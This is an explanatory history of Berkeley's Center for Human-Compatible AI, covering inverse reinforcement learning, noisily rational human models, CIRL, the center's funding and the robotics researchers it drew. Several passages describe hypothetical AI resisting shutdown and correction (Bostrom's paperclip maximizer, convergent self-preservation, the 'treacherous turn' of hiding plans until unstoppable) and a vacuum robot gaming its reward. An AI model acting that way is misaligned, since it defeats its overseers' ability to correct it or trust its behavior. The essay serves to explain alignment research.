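# The Founding of Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI and Its Pull on Robotics Researchers

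## Inferring human goals in robotics, and the worry about advanced AI, before 2016

The computer scientist Stuart Russell launched the Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (CHAI) at the University of California, Berkeley, in August 2016. It works on value alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue what people actually want. Its founding faculty included roboticists. Students from robotics, reinforcement learning and human-robot interaction (HRI, the study of how robots should act with and around people) took up alignment there, especially in Anca Dragan's group.

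Their papers drew on two bodies of work that had developed mostly separately, though Russell contributed to both. One was a set of methods, dating from the late 1990s, for inferring a person's goals from her behavior. The other was the argument, which reached a wide public in 2014, that a very capable machine with the wrong goal would be dangerous and hard to stop.

### Who writes the reward

Researchers usually model an agent that makes a series of decisions as a Markov decision process. It consists of the states the world can be in, the actions open to the agent, the probability of each next state given the present state and action, and a reward function that scores states or actions. The agent's task is to maximize total reward, and a discount factor between 0 and 1 usually makes later reward count for less. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action.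 A policy picks an action in every state, and the optimal policy has the highest expected total reward. Planning calculates the optimal policy when the probabilities are known, while reinforcement learning finds it by trial and error when they are not.

Designers can write a reward function incorrectly, though the usual assumption is that they have not. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016) repeats a textbook example, in which a robot vacuum cleaner earns reward for the dirt it cleans up but can also empty its own container. Suppose that the floor holds one load of dirt, each load cleaned up earns 1 point, and the discount is 0.9 per step. A robot that cleans the floor and stops earns 1 point, while one that cleans, dumps the dirt and cleans again forever earns 1 + 0.81 + 0.66 + ..., or about 5.3. The optimal policy therefore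 leaves the floor dirty half the time, a problem the designer can fix by rewarding a clean floor instead.

Engineers often spend significant effort adjusting the reward until the optimal policy performs the task they had in mind, according to the reference-work entry *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, who wrote his doctorate at Berkeley under Dragan, Russell and the roboticist Pieter Abbeel, similarly recalled in an interview on AXRP, a podcast about AI risk, that getting the behavior he wanted from a system was simply part of his job when he worked on robot motion planning. He said nobody needed a formal theory of it because the systems ran largely under laboratory conditions, where someone could retry a failed experiment.

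### From behavior back to reward

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward function from a person's observed behavior. Russell posed the problem in 1998, and an overview on LessWrong, a forum with much discussion of AI risk, gives two of his reasons, neither of which concerns dangerous machines. To learn what people or animals want, scientists must reconstruct their reward functions, which can't be observed directly. A machine that learns a task from a demonstrator may also do better if it first learns what the demonstrator is trying to achieve.

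Two years later Russell and Andrew Ng published *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, which characterizes every reward function that would make a given policy optimal. Suppose that an expert takes action 1 in every state. Let P₁ be the table of transition probabilities under that action, Pₐ the table under some other action a, R the list of rewards and γ the discount factor. As The Gradient's *Learning from humans*, an explainer from 2018, sets the result out, the expert's policy is optimal exactly when, for every other action a,

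(P₁ − Pₐ)(I − γP₁)⁻¹R ≥ 0.

Here I is the identity matrix, and (I − γP₁)⁻¹R gives the long-run value of each state if the expert keeps taking action 1. The first bracket compares where action 1 leads with where action a leads. The condition requires that action 1 never leads somewhere worse, on average, than action a does.

Far too many reward functions satisfy this condition. A reward of zero everywhere does, since every policy is then optimal. Ng and Russell called this problem degeneracy, and they dealt with it by preferring reward functions that make the expert's action better than the next best action by the widest margin and that keep the rewards small and few. The condition and these preferences can be written together as a linear program, which computers solve efficiently. This way of choosing is still a heuristic, and nothing in the expert's behavior singles out the chosen reward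 function.

In 2004, Abbeel and Ng brought the method closer to robotics in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Their motivating example was driving, where it is hard to specify how to trade off speed against caution. They treated the reward as a weighted sum of known features and gave an algorithm for learning the task from an expert. But real experts make mistakes, and Ng and Russell had already identified imperfect behavior as a problem for later work.

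*Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) offered an answer by assigning every possible path a probability proportional to exp(θ · f), where f counts the path's features (miles of interstate, number of hard left turns) and θ holds the weight the person gives to each. Equally good paths get equal probability, and better paths get exponentially more. Many probability distributions match the average features of the observed paths. The method is named for choosing the one with maximum entropy, which adds no preference beyond that match and leads to this formula.

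Ziebart and colleagues tracked 25 Pittsburgh taxi drivers by GPS for twelve weeks and over 100,000 miles, on a road network of more than 300,000 segments. They fitted the weights on a fifth of the usable trips and predicted the rest from origin and destination alone. On average, the most likely route under their model shared 78.8% of its distance with the driver's actual route. Assuming that drivers take the fastest road gave 72.4%, and the closest rival IRL method gave 77.7%. The approach mattered mainly because it offered a workable way to learn from people who do not behave perfectly, since its accuracy was only about one percentage point above that rival's. They intended it for recommending routes, guessing destinations and warning drivers of traffic ahead.

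### People who choose well most of the time

The same idea for a single choice is the noisily rational model, also called Boltzmann-rational. People choose better options more often, but not always:

P(action) is proportional to exp(beta × reward).

Beta measures how reliably a person picks what she prefers. When beta is zero, she chooses at random, and as it grows, she comes close to never making a mistake.

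For example, a robot sees a woman reach for the left of two cups. The cup she prefers is worth 1 to her and the other 0, beta is 1, and the robot initially considers either preference equally likely. The probability that she reaches left is e / (e + 1), or 0.73, if she prefers the left cup and 1 / (e + 1), or 0.27, if she prefers the right. By Bayes' rule, the robot's probability that she prefers the left cup is 0.73 after one reach. A second reach to the left multiplies the odds by e again, raising the probability to 0.88.

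With beta at 3, each reach multiplies the odds by e³, about 20, and the robot becomes nearly certain almost at once.

| What the robot has seen | Belief in "left" if beta = 1 | Belief in "left" if beta = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| One reach to the left | 0.73 | 0.95 |
| Two reaches to the left | 0.88 | 0.998 |
| One to the left, one to the right | 0.50 | 0.50 |

All of this depends on the human model, the assumed link between what a person wants and what she does. Suppose that the woman's true beta is 1 and the robot's designer has set it to 3. She will reach for the cup she likes less about 27% of the time, and if her first reach is one of these mistakes, the robot will be 95% sure of the wrong answer. Her choices between the cups cannot reveal beta on their own, because beta and the size of the reward enter the model only as a product. A careless person with a strong preference can therefore behave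 exactly like a careful person with a weak one. Ziebart and colleagues used no separate beta and let the scale of the weights serve the same purpose.

The cup example is a simple case of preference inference, which means estimating what a person wants from demonstrations, corrections, comparisons or other behavior. Such methods were common by the early 2010s, and in her doctoral work Dragan had reversed the problem by planning robot motions that let an observer infer the robot's goal.

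### A wrong objective that resists correction

The second body of work came from philosophy. Nick Bostrom, who founded and directed the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, published *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies* in 2014. Its best-known illustration is a machine whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. Bostrom (2014) explained in *Nick Bostrom on artificial intelligence* that such a machine, if powerful enough, might eliminate people to stop them from switching it off, because it would then make fewer paperclips. It might also use the atoms in their bodies.

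The argument relies on what the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, in an exposition of the book, calls convergent sub-goals. If something raises an agent's chance of success whatever its final goal is, then agents of all kinds are likely to pursue it. Staying in operation is one example. Keeping its present goal is another, because an agent whose goal people have rewritten will no longer work toward the old one. So a system with a mistaken objective has a reason, even without malice, to resist the very repair its makers would want to make. Such a system lacks what researchers now call corrigibility, a willingness to let people correct it or switch it off.

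Testing might not reveal the problem in time. *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an excerpt from the book, describes an AI whose final goal is to make its project's sponsor happy. While the AI is weak, it can do that only by being useful and pleasant, and the sponsor grows happier as it improves. Once it is capable enough, it finds that electrodes in the sponsor's brain would serve the goal more reliably, and it might hide this plan until nobody could stop it. Bostrom called this the treacherous turn. It means that engineers can learn little from good behavior in the laboratory about a system much more capable than the one they tested.

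The vacuum cleaner's reward function is also wrong, but the owner sees dirt on the floor, switches the machine off and complains to the manufacturer, who writes a better one. Bostrom's argument applies when this kind of correction fails because the system can foresee being switched off and act to prevent it. No robot of 2014 came near that. Bostrom gave no date for such a system, but he cited a survey of AI experts whose median estimate put even odds on human-level machine intelligence by mid-century. He said his concern "has nothing in particular to do with robotics", since the danger lay in a future machine's mind, not its body.

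Many people in computing were unpersuaded. In *The Myth Of AI*, the computer scientist Jaron Lanier (2014) called the fear of an AI takeover a mythology with the shape of a religion. He argued that if cheap drones start killing people, it makes little difference whether teenagers or an algorithm direct them, and that the thing to control is the drone. He also argued that no existing algorithm was good enough to run such an attack by itself. This second point was about the technology of the day. The first is harder to reconcile with Bostrom's case, in which the machine's planning defeats attempts to control the hardware, including by manipulating people into acting for it.

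### Russell joins the two

Russell (2014) answered Lanier in *Of myths and moonshine*, a comment on the same website that put the worry in terms an engineer would recognize. He argued that when a system optimizes over many variables but its objective includes only some of them, it will often push the others to extreme values, and one of those may be something people care about. For example, a delivery robot scored only on its arrival time would pass as close to pedestrians as the shortest route required. The Future of Humanity Institute quoted the comment at length and presented it as a description of the institute's own position. Russell also argued in the same passage that, for practical reasons, people would have to solve value alignment even for fairly unintelligent systems that work around humans, a claim that Bostrom's book needed less.

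He developed this in a further piece for Edge, the online magazine that had published the exchange. AI, he wrote, had followed operations research, statistics and economics in taking the objective as given from outside. When a machine did something stupid, its makers could blame the objective and call the decisions excellent. He argued that this should change because misaligned machines more capable than humans might cause "species-ending problems" and because, much sooner, household robots and self-driving cars would need to share a good part of human values. He suggested using a form of IRL. A robot that watches its owner make coffee should learn that coffee is good for the owner in the morning, without acquiring the goal of getting coffee for itself. It should also start out very uncertain about human values and avoid risk, so that it consults people before doing anything serious.

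In January 2015 Russell drafted an open letter calling for research to keep AI "robust and beneficial", and thousands signed it. That March he told Quanta Magazine (*Concerns of an Artificial Intelligence Pioneer*, 2015) that he was working on where a machine might get an approximation of human values, and he again named IRL as one answer. In the same interview he discussed both Bostrom's paperclips and a domestic robot that cooks the family cat because the fridge is empty and the children are hungry. He said that one such accident would stop people from buying the robots.

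Russell had thus helped start IRL some sixteen years before he began warning the public about AI, and he was now proposing it for a purpose that its early papers had not stated. His worry about AI predated those warnings. He told Quanta Magazine that the first edition of his textbook, from 1994, had a section titled "What if we do succeed?" because people in AI seemed to give the question little thought. It is unclear whether that question influenced his 1998 proposal.

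In the research agenda that accompanied the open letter, Russell and colleagues also linked near-term and long-term problems. The vacuum cleaner appears under short-term priorities. The long-term part first returns to the short-term themes for more powerful systems, adding a few problems that arise only with those systems, such as how to verify a system that rewrites itself. A roboticist could accept most of the agenda without having an opinion about superintelligence.

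### Two readings of what came next

According to the reframing view, the center's robotics papers restated problems the field already had. Engineers had always struggled to write reward functions and had been inferring them from imperfect behavior since the 2000s, so the term "value alignment" gave existing work a new name and a larger audience.

According to the import view, those papers brought concerns about advanced AI into robotics. Roboticists had methods for estimating a person's goal, but they had little reason to ask what a machine would do if its estimate were wrong and it could stop people from correcting it.

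The papers' stated purposes do not settle which of these views is right. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), which cast value alignment as a game in which only the person knows the shared reward at the start, cites Bostrom on the long-term future of AI and mentions the design of usable systems in the same sentence. The mathematics is better evidence. If a reader could remove every mention of advanced AI without changing the point of any definition or theorem, that favors the reframing view, whereas a model built around a machine's incentive to avoid correction favors the other. Experiments on difficulties that robots already had also favor the reframing view, while experiments on difficulties that only a far more capable system would pose favor the other. Dates matter too, because the arguments made in 2014 had little influence on lines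 of work that researchers had already begun.

The researchers' own recollections also matter, because a published paper may leave out what motivated its authors. Hadfield-Menell told AXRP that one idea behind the 2016 paper, about the limits on how well people can communicate their goals, was probably not something "you could get through peer review in 2015". The absence of a concern from a paper is therefore weaker evidence that its authors didn't have it. But he was speaking years later, after he had become known for his work on alignment, and his account is more reliable where drafts, talks or earlier papers support it.

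## How the center was founded and whom it drew, 2014 to 2019

### Before the launch

Hadfield-Menell moved from robotics to value alignment before the center existed. CHAI's roster, *Our People*, lists a master's degree at MIT with Leslie Kaelbling and Tomás Lozano-Pérez, who are known for their work on robot planning, and a doctorate at Berkeley that he began in 2013. He described the change in a 2018 podcast interview with the Future of Life Institute, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Inferring Human Preferences with Dylan Hadfield-Menell*. The institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, had paid for some of Russell's earlier research.

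Hadfield-Menell said that he started in robotics, specifically hierarchical robotics, where a planner splits a large task into smaller ones before it works out the robot's movements. Towards the end of his first year, his adviser returned from a sabbatical and began talking about value alignment and about AI as a threat to humanity's survival. Hadfield-Menell started to think about how the right objectives get into AI systems, and about a year later he made this his main research subject. He did not name the adviser, but it was almost certainly Russell, since he then said that he and Russell had started working on the theory of the problem together.

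If we count from 2013, the first conversations took place around mid-2014 and the decision came around mid-2015. He also said that the subject had taken up most of his thinking for the past three years, which also points to 2015. People often misremember dates, but his two accounts agree with each other and with the period when Russell was publishing his own warnings.

Hadfield-Menell and Russell first asked what a system would have to do, at least in theory, to count as well aligned. They saw wrong objectives as "a bug in the theory". Both objected to taking the reward function as given, an assumption that Hadfield-Menell told the Future of Life Institute had put "blinders on the field". That line of thought led them to CIRL. Hadfield-Menell had already met wrong reward functions while getting robots to carry out tasks, but he dates his interest in them as a research problem to the conversations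 with his adviser.

In spring 2016, before the center was founded, Russell and Dragan taught a graduate course called Human-Compatible AI. Jaime Fisac, a doctoral student in control and robotics, became interested in the work through that course, according to the *CHAI 2020 Progress Report* (Russell, 2020).

The first version of the CIRL paper went online in June 2016, and the center launched at the end of August, though Conn (2016), in *New Center for Human-Compatible AI*, describes the paper as published in the month of the launch. Hadfield-Menell wrote the paper with his three advisers, Russell, Abbeel and Dragan, so both roboticists on the center's founding faculty had worked with Russell on value alignment before the center existed. In a statement that Conn quotes, Russell credited the Future of Life Institute with funding the earlier work.

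Up to this point, Russell himself had attracted the researchers. He had turned one student's attention to the problem, interested others through a course and written a paper with two robotics professors. Concrete talks with the main funder began in 2016, so plans for the center may have overlapped with the course, but they can't explain Hadfield-Menell's decision the year before.

### The founding grant

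Berkeley announced the center on 29 August 2016. Most of the money came from Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that treats advanced AI as a possible global catastrophe, which recommended $5,555,550 over five years. It named seven co-investigators and collaborators besides Russell:

- at Berkeley, Pieter Abbeel and Anca Dragan in computer science and Tom Griffiths in psychology;
- at Cornell, the computer scientists Bart Selman and Joseph Halpern;
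- at Michigan, the computer scientists Michael Wellman and Satinder Singh Baveja.

Only Abbeel and Dragan worked mainly on robots. Singh Baveja's field was reinforcement learning, and the others worked on subjects such as automated reasoning, game theory and human cognition.

Open Philanthropy explicitly intended the grant to draw people into AI safety. It expected a center to make it much easier for curious researchers to learn about the subject and perhaps build careers on it. It also hoped that researchers who already worked on safety would have more time for it, and that a well-funded center at a major university would secure the subject's place within machine learning. Open Philanthropy's staff were studying how donors had helped create earlier academic fields, and their impression so far was that successful efforts very commonly paid for new centers. They also wanted to support Russell,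 because they knew of no comparably senior mainstream academic who was more focused on the risks of advanced AI.

Russell estimated that a fully funded center could spend $1.5 million to $2 million in its first year and about $7 million a year later. Spread evenly, the grant came to $1.1 million a year, 56% to 74% of the first-year figure. He was also receiving about $1.5 million over ten years from the Leverhulme Trust, a British charity, about $340,000 from the Future of Life Institute, and about $280,000 from the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the US military's research funder, but he had already committed most of this money or soon would. Open Philanthropy understood that he would not announce a center without substantial new funding. He had also applied to the National Science Foundation for roughly $7 million to $10 million over ten years, but Open Philanthropy chose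 not to wait for the answer, partly because such grants are very competitive.

In 2016 the center's main funder also forecast a 50% chance that, two years later, the center would both be spending at least $2 million a year and have a reasonably good reputation in the field, in the view of at least one of the funder's own technical advisers. The grant alone could not cover that spending unless the center used it early, so the forecast depended partly on other donors. Even the main funder was unsure how large or well regarded the center would become, so a student who joined in the first year was joining Russell and his colleagues more than an established institution.

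The research topics suggested in the grant include learning values from several kinds of source, such as text and video; values that rest on loosely defined terms, such as "health"; the effects of human inconsistency; and trade-offs among people. The topics do not mention robots, but press coverage gave them a prominent place. Popular Science's *UC Berkeley Is Investigating How To Design Robots* said the center was seeking robots that learn what matters to people by watching them. Khan's (2016) report for the Los Angeles Times, *Could artificial intelligence help humanity?*, ran with a photograph of a robot in Abbeel's laboratory planning how to do laundry. Russell told Khan that his aim was "primarily to look at these long-term questions" of how to design AI whose results people are guaranteed to be happy with, and that useful software or devices would be a bonus.

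The founders also differed in which dangers they stressed. In an interview for Carmichael's *How UC Berkeley's New Center Could Prevent a Military A.I. Apocalypse*, Selman named an arms race in autonomous weapons as the most concrete risk he saw. He also looked forward to benefits such as household robots that help old people stay in their homes. Robotics students could have found a familiar problem in the launch coverage, as could students worried about superintelligence.

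### Money after the launch

The same funder kept giving money, some of it through the center and some by other routes. The table lists the main grants, as recorded by Open Philanthropy and by Good Ventures, the foundation that funds much of Open Philanthropy's giving.

| Date | Amount | Recipient | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2016 | $5,555,550 | The center | Launch, over five years |
| July 2017 | $403,890 | Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative | Contractors and part-time staff to help the center, and the initiative's own core staff |
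| October 2017 | $1,450,016 | Sergey Levine and Anca Dragan | Four-year AI safety project |
| November 2018 | $1,145,000 | Pieter Abbeel and Aviv Tamar | Three years of work on robustness and interpretability |
| 2019 | $200,000 | The center | Student and postdoc research, over two years |
| After January 2019 | $705,000 | Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative | Machine learning researchers and further help for the center |
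| January 2021 | $11,955,246 | The center | Research and student training, over five years |

The 2021 grant, whose amount Open Philanthropy updated in April 2024, comes to $2.4 million a year, more than twice the annual rate of the founding grant. Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (2021)* gives the grant's date.

The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative is a nonprofit that gives university researchers help their universities find awkward to provide. It was incorporated in February 2017, according to Timelines' *Timeline of Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative*. Open Philanthropy had the impression that academic institutions often struggle to spend money flexibly on technical and administrative help. By mid-2017 the initiative had provided the center with web development and event coordination, and it might go on to hire research engineers,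 software developers or illustrators. The mathematician Andrew Critch helped launch both the initiative and the center while on leave from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI. In March 2018 he became the center's first research scientist, according to Timelines' *Timeline of Center for Human-Compatible AI*. He came to a Berkeley department from the AI-risk community, whereas a roboticist who takes up alignment moves in the opposite direction.

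The grant to Levine and Dragan is the clearest case of funding aimed at robotics researchers. Open Philanthropy's *UC Berkeley — AI Safety Research* dates it to October 2017. Each professor would spend about 20% of their time on the project, and four graduate students would help. Levine and Dragan planned to start with how a badly specified objective can make a robotic system misbehave, and their proposal, *An Empirical Exploration of AI Safety*, connected careless objectives with long-term safety. Open Philanthropy said it wanted to encourage top researchers to work on alignment and so build a pipeline of young researchers.

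But the grant went to two professors, not to the center, and Levine was not one of the center's founding investigators. Some of the center's apparent influence on Berkeley robotics may therefore have come from a donor who backed several of the same people directly. Dragan's interest also predated the grant, since she had taught the course with Russell and written the CIRL paper more than a year earlier. The grant paid students to carry that interest further. The funder was still supporting her laboratory in February 2025, with $775,000, according to Open Philanthropy's *UC Berkeley — InterACT Lab*.

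### Routes into alignment work

Besides courses, people came to the center's subject through shared supervisors, research funding, workshops, internships and a common technical language. Much of the evidence comes from the center's own progress report. The center had every reason to present itself as influential, so the individual cases are stronger evidence than the general claims.

**Joint supervision** put a robotics student in regular contact with Russell. Hadfield-Menell, with his three advisers, is the obvious example. But it did not always lead to alignment research. Abbeel and Russell also supervised Thanard Kurutach, a doctoral student from 2016 to 2020 who graduated in AI and robotics with a thesis called *Learning, Planning, and Acting with Models*. Nothing in his entry in CHAI's roster suggests that he changed subject.

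Open Philanthropy gave the $200,000 for graduate students and postdocs, and its grant to Levine and Dragan provided for four students. It named none of them, so the records do not show whether any particular student took up alignment because of the funding. Karthika Mohan, one of the center's early postdocs, arrived in 2017 after a doctorate with Judea Pearl on causal inference, not robotics.

The center held its first workshop on 5 and 6 May 2017, and attendance rose from 30 that year to 50, then 90, then 150 in 2020, when the pandemic moved the meeting online. Russell reported that a little over half of the 2020 participants said they had made significant changes to their work as a result. But the participants were mostly sympathetic already, because the organizers chose them from the recommendations of earlier participants and sought people with a strong interest in reducing existential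 risk, though each year brought some newcomers. Dorsa Sadigh, a Stanford roboticist who gave a plenary talk in 2020, had known the center's people since her doctorate at Berkeley.

The center's internships began in 2017. Beth Barnes, one of the first interns, worked on algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) and proved some of their properties. She had already co-founded a society devoted to humanity's long-run future as a student at Cambridge, and the center gave her a place to work on that concern.

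Steven Wang came to the center through robotics. As a Berkeley undergraduate, he worked with Dragan and Fisac on predicting what people will do and on how far a robot should trust those predictions. He then interned at the center, where he and Hadfield-Menell extended inverse reward design, a method that treats a designer's written reward function as evidence about the intended one. He stayed on as a research engineer. Working with Dragan made the move easy for him, but according to CHAI, his interest in AI safety came from a career guide by 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that advises people on careers with a large social impact.

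A shared technical language may have mattered more to roboticists than to anyone else. Russell claimed that the CIRL papers made it easier for many researchers to discuss alignment between one system and one person in technical detail. Fisac's work gives this claim some support. With Dragan, Griffiths, Hadfield-Menell and Vael Gates, a doctoral student in cognitive science, he solved the CIRL game for the case where a person teaches deliberately and the robot knows it. Because dynamic games are a standard tool in control theory, a student trained in that field could start working on this one without first forming a view about superintelligence.

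The center could also use the same language to claim work that it may not have caused. Russell counted 12 of the 21 papers that Fisac had written since July 2016, and 33 of Sadigh's 44, as directly related to the center's research goals. One of Sadigh's examples concerns congestion on roads that self-driving cars share with human drivers. The progress report describes it as an early study of how many people and many AI systems interact. That description is fair, but a traffic engineer could have written the paper purely out of interest in traffic. The count doesn't distinguish papers that the center inspired from those that only suited its aims.

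There is some evidence that the center's name itself attracted students by the end of the period. The doctoral admissions committee for Berkeley's AI laboratory saw a growing number of applicants mention the center in their statements, and a record six new students joined in autumn 2020 to work with Russell and Dragan. Russell gave no count of those applicants, and several of the center's own professors sat on the committee. Still, applicants could name the center only after it existed, so Russell's conversations in 2014 could not have produced this effect.

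### Members, late arrivals and collaborators

The dates vary considerably between researchers. The table gives each researcher's field before the center and their earliest documented tie to it or to Russell's work on alignment.

| Researcher | Earlier field | Earliest documented tie | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dylan Hadfield-Menell | Hierarchical robotics | Conversations with his adviser, about 2014 | Doctoral student |
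| Anca Dragan | Robotics and HRI | Course taught with Russell, spring 2016 | Founding co-investigator |
| Jaime Fisac | Control and robotics | The same course | Doctoral student |
| Pieter Abbeel | Robot learning | CIRL paper, June 2016 | Founding co-investigator |
| Smitha Milli | None as a doctoral student | A course, probably that of spring 2016 | Doctoral student from 2017 |
| Rohin Shah | Programming languages | Joined in autumn 2017 | Doctoral student |
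| Dorsa Sadigh | Control and formal methods | Collaboration with Dragan, by 2017 | Collaborator, later listed as an alumna |

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Fisac and Abbeel, the members with a documented past in robotics, all had ties that predated the center's launch. "Pull" is therefore misleading for them if it means that the center attracted people who would otherwise have stayed away. Without Open Philanthropy's money, Russell would probably still have kept these four as colleagues, but he could hardly have had the larger organization that grew up around them. By 2020 the center had nine faculty investigators, about 25 doctoral students and a staff of five, counting its branches at Michigan and Cornell.

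The roboticists also differed in how much of their work they gave to the subject. Dragan had come from a doctorate in robotics at Carnegie Mellon, and CHAI's roster still describes her goal as robots that work "with, around, and in support of people". For Abbeel, the center was one commitment among several. He had been a professor at Berkeley since 2008, where his group had taught a robot to pick up and fold crumpled laundry, and during 2016 and 2017 he was also a research scientist at OpenAI. The roster lists AI safety last among his interests. Fisac had worked on keeping robots from colliding with people and with each other. He could stay in that field because he hoped that making such robots safe in the short term would yield insights into the long-term problem.

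Russell named Milli among the students whom the center's courses had helped to interest in its work. *Should Robots be Obedient?*, a May 2017 paper with Milli as first author, examines when a robot should follow orders. The spring 2016 course is the only one on Russell's list that came before the paper. Milli's doctorate ran from 2017 to 2022, so the interest came first and there was no earlier doctoral subject to continue or abandon.

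Shah changed subject after the launch, but he did not come from robotics. He had started his doctorate in 2014 with Ras Bodik on program synthesis, in which a computer writes a program from a description of what it should do. In his fourth year he became convinced that building safe, aligned AI was important, and he then joined the center to work with Dragan and Abbeel on inferring people's preferences, a subject that roboticists had studied for years. Shah came to robotics' methods because he was worried about AI, whereas Fisac knew the methods first. It was not unusual for those who came later to have backgrounds outside robotics. Michael Dennis had worked in theoretical computer science, and Adam Gleave came from a machine learning group at Cambridge.

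It is less clear whether the center recruited Andrea Bajcsy and Andreea Bobu. Both wrote papers with Dragan about how robots misread people, and Russell listed those papers among the center's results. One of Bobu's, which proposed a new model of how people choose among similar options, won the prize for best technical paper at the main HRI conference in 2020. But neither researcher appears in CHAI's roster, which includes alumni, and neither document mentions either of them leaving another field for alignment. It is safer to call them roboticists who worked with Dragan on problems the center also cared about.

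Sadigh presents the opposite difficulty, because the roster does list her. She was a doctoral student in Shankar Sastry's laboratory at Berkeley from 2012 to 2017, and she met the center's people through a collaboration with Dragan while looking for a formal way to include people in her models. Her doctorate ended within about a year of the launch. Her entry describes research on safe and adaptive human-robot interaction and does not mention value alignment. She went to Stanford with a research program that overlapped with the center's, but the record supports a collaboration with Dragan, not a change of allegiance.

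## The view that the papers restated problems robotics already had

The best evidence for the reframing view predates the center. As a doctoral student in robotics, Dragan worked on robots that infer people's goals, several years before she and Russell took up value alignment together. If her Berkeley papers continued that research, they might have looked much the same without any worry about advanced AI.

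### Goal inference at Carnegie Mellon

At Carnegie Mellon, Dragan and her adviser, Siddhartha Srinivasa, worked on assistive teleoperation, in which an operator steers a robot arm, for example with a joystick, and the robot helps. Steering an arm with many joints is slow and awkward, so the robot predicts which object the operator is reaching for and combines the operator's commands with its own motion toward that object. Dragan and Srinivasa described the approach in *Formalizing Assistive Teleoperation* (2012) and *A Policy-Blending Formalism for Shared Control* (2013).

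The prediction depends on the noisily rational model, with the cost of a path, such as its length, in place of reward. To get exact probabilities, the robot would have to add up every path she could have taken. The 2012 work used a Laplace approximation, which estimates such a sum from the region around the best path, as Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, noted when they surveyed the field. In simplified form, the result is

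P(object | movement so far) is proportional to P(object) × exp(−detour).

The detour is the cost that the operator's movement so far has added to the lowest-cost path to that object. Suppose she has added 0.2 for a cup and 2 for a phone, and the robot started with equal probabilities for both objects. The probability that she wants the cup is then 0.82 / (0.82 + 0.14), or about 0.86, and the robot can start helping her toward it.

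In legible motion, the roles are reversed, and a person watching the robot has to infer what it is reaching for. If two cups stand close together, the shortest paths to them are nearly the same at first, so she can't tell which cup the robot is reaching for until late in the motion. A legible motion toward the left cup swings out to the left from the start, which makes the path longer but the goal obvious. To plan such a motion, the robot needs a model of how the watcher infers its goal. In *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (2013), Dragan, Kenton Lee and Srinivasa assumed that she expects the robot to move efficiently, and so infers its goal with much the same formula that the robot used to infer the operator's.

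By 2013, a year before Bostrom's book came out, Dragan was already modeling people as noisily rational and inferring their goals with Bayesian methods, and her robots acted on the results. Her doctoral work was narrower than what followed at Berkeley, because the goal was one object from a short list and the robot already knew how to reach it. Her later papers dealt with how a person wants a task done, which requires a reward function. But roboticists had been learning reward functions from demonstrations since 2004, so she did not need a new motive for this extension either.

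### Dragan's account of her motives

In January 2017 Dragan attended a conference on beneficial AI and signed the Asilomar principles, the guidelines for AI research that came out of it. When Conn (2017) asked her why in *Anca Dragan Interview*, she said that robotics, and AI as a whole, had been defining its problem "by leaving people out". In robotics, she said, researchers had defined how a robot should move without accounting for people, and had defined learning from demonstration as if people could demonstrate tasks perfectly. She expected to see the same mistake more and more across AI. On this account the lesson went from robotics to the rest of AI, the opposite direction from the import view.

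One remark she made in the same interview favors the import view. Designers might require a robot to obey whenever people tell it to switch off, she said, but a sufficiently intelligent robot might find ways to stop them from telling it. She conceded that this sounded far off but pointed out that designers already sometimes write down one constraint when they mean something more general. She clearly knew Bostrom's kind of argument and took it seriously. But the interviewer was asking about principles for advanced AI, so we would expect some talk of intelligent machines that resist control. Dragan also kept returning to robotics without being asked about it, which is more telling.

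The Future of Life Institute's undated statement *Anca Dragan* must come after the interview, because it calls her an associate professor and she was still an assistant professor in January 2017. In it she says she is "highly skeptical" that current progress will lead to general AI anytime soon. She also lists "value alignment or preference learning" as a single research interest, which is very close to the reframing view. Yet she warns that the side effects of capable but narrow AI tools could be catastrophic for society, so her doubts about general AI don't show that she saw alignment as ordinary engineering.

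By July 2025 Dragan was working on Gemini at Google DeepMind, and she gave an invited talk, *What to optimize for*, at the International Conference on Machine Learning. In the abstract, she traced her interest to "an intuition in grad school" that choosing what to optimize is deeper and harder than working out how to optimize it, and wrote that this became a central pursuit once she was on the faculty. People looking back over a career tend to find a single theme in it, so this is weaker evidence than anything she wrote at the time. But the legibility paper does fit her account, because it changed what a motion planner optimizes from efficiency to how easily an observer can interpret the motion.

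### Learning from a push

In *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction*, Bajcsy, Losey and colleagues (2017) imagined a robot that carries a coffee mug too high above a table. The mug would break if it slipped, so a person pushes the arm down. Under impedance control, a standard method that lets the arm give way like a spring, the robot treats her push as a disturbance and returns to its planned path as soon as she lets go, so she has to keep pushing. The paper argued that the robot should instead treat the push as a sign that its objective is wrong, and correct the objective while it is still carrying the mug.

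They wrote the reward as

reward = θ · φ − λ‖u‖².

Here φ lists features of the motion, such as height above the table, and θ holds the weight the person gives to each. The force she applies is u, and λ sets how heavily the robot is penalized for her effort. As in CIRL, she knows θ and the robot doesn't. Her pushes are evidence about θ, and the robot assumes she chooses them rationally but with some noise.

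An exact solution would take far too long to compute while the arm is moving, so Bajcsy and colleagues simplified the problem. The robot keeps one best estimate of θ instead of a probability for every possible value. It plans as if it will learn θ at the next step, which means that it never acts just to gather information. And it reads each push as a request for a whole path. It bends its planned path smoothly in the direction of the push and treats the bent path as the one the person wants. If Φ is a path's total for each feature and α is a learning rate, the new estimate is

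new θ = old θ + α × (Φ of the bent path − Φ of the planned path).

For example, suppose the robot starts with a weight of 0 on height, so the mug's height doesn't affect its choice of path. The heights along its planned path add up to 10, those along the bent path add up to 7, and α is 0.1. The new weight is 0.1 × (7 − 10), or −0.3. Higher paths now score worse, so the robot plans a lower one.

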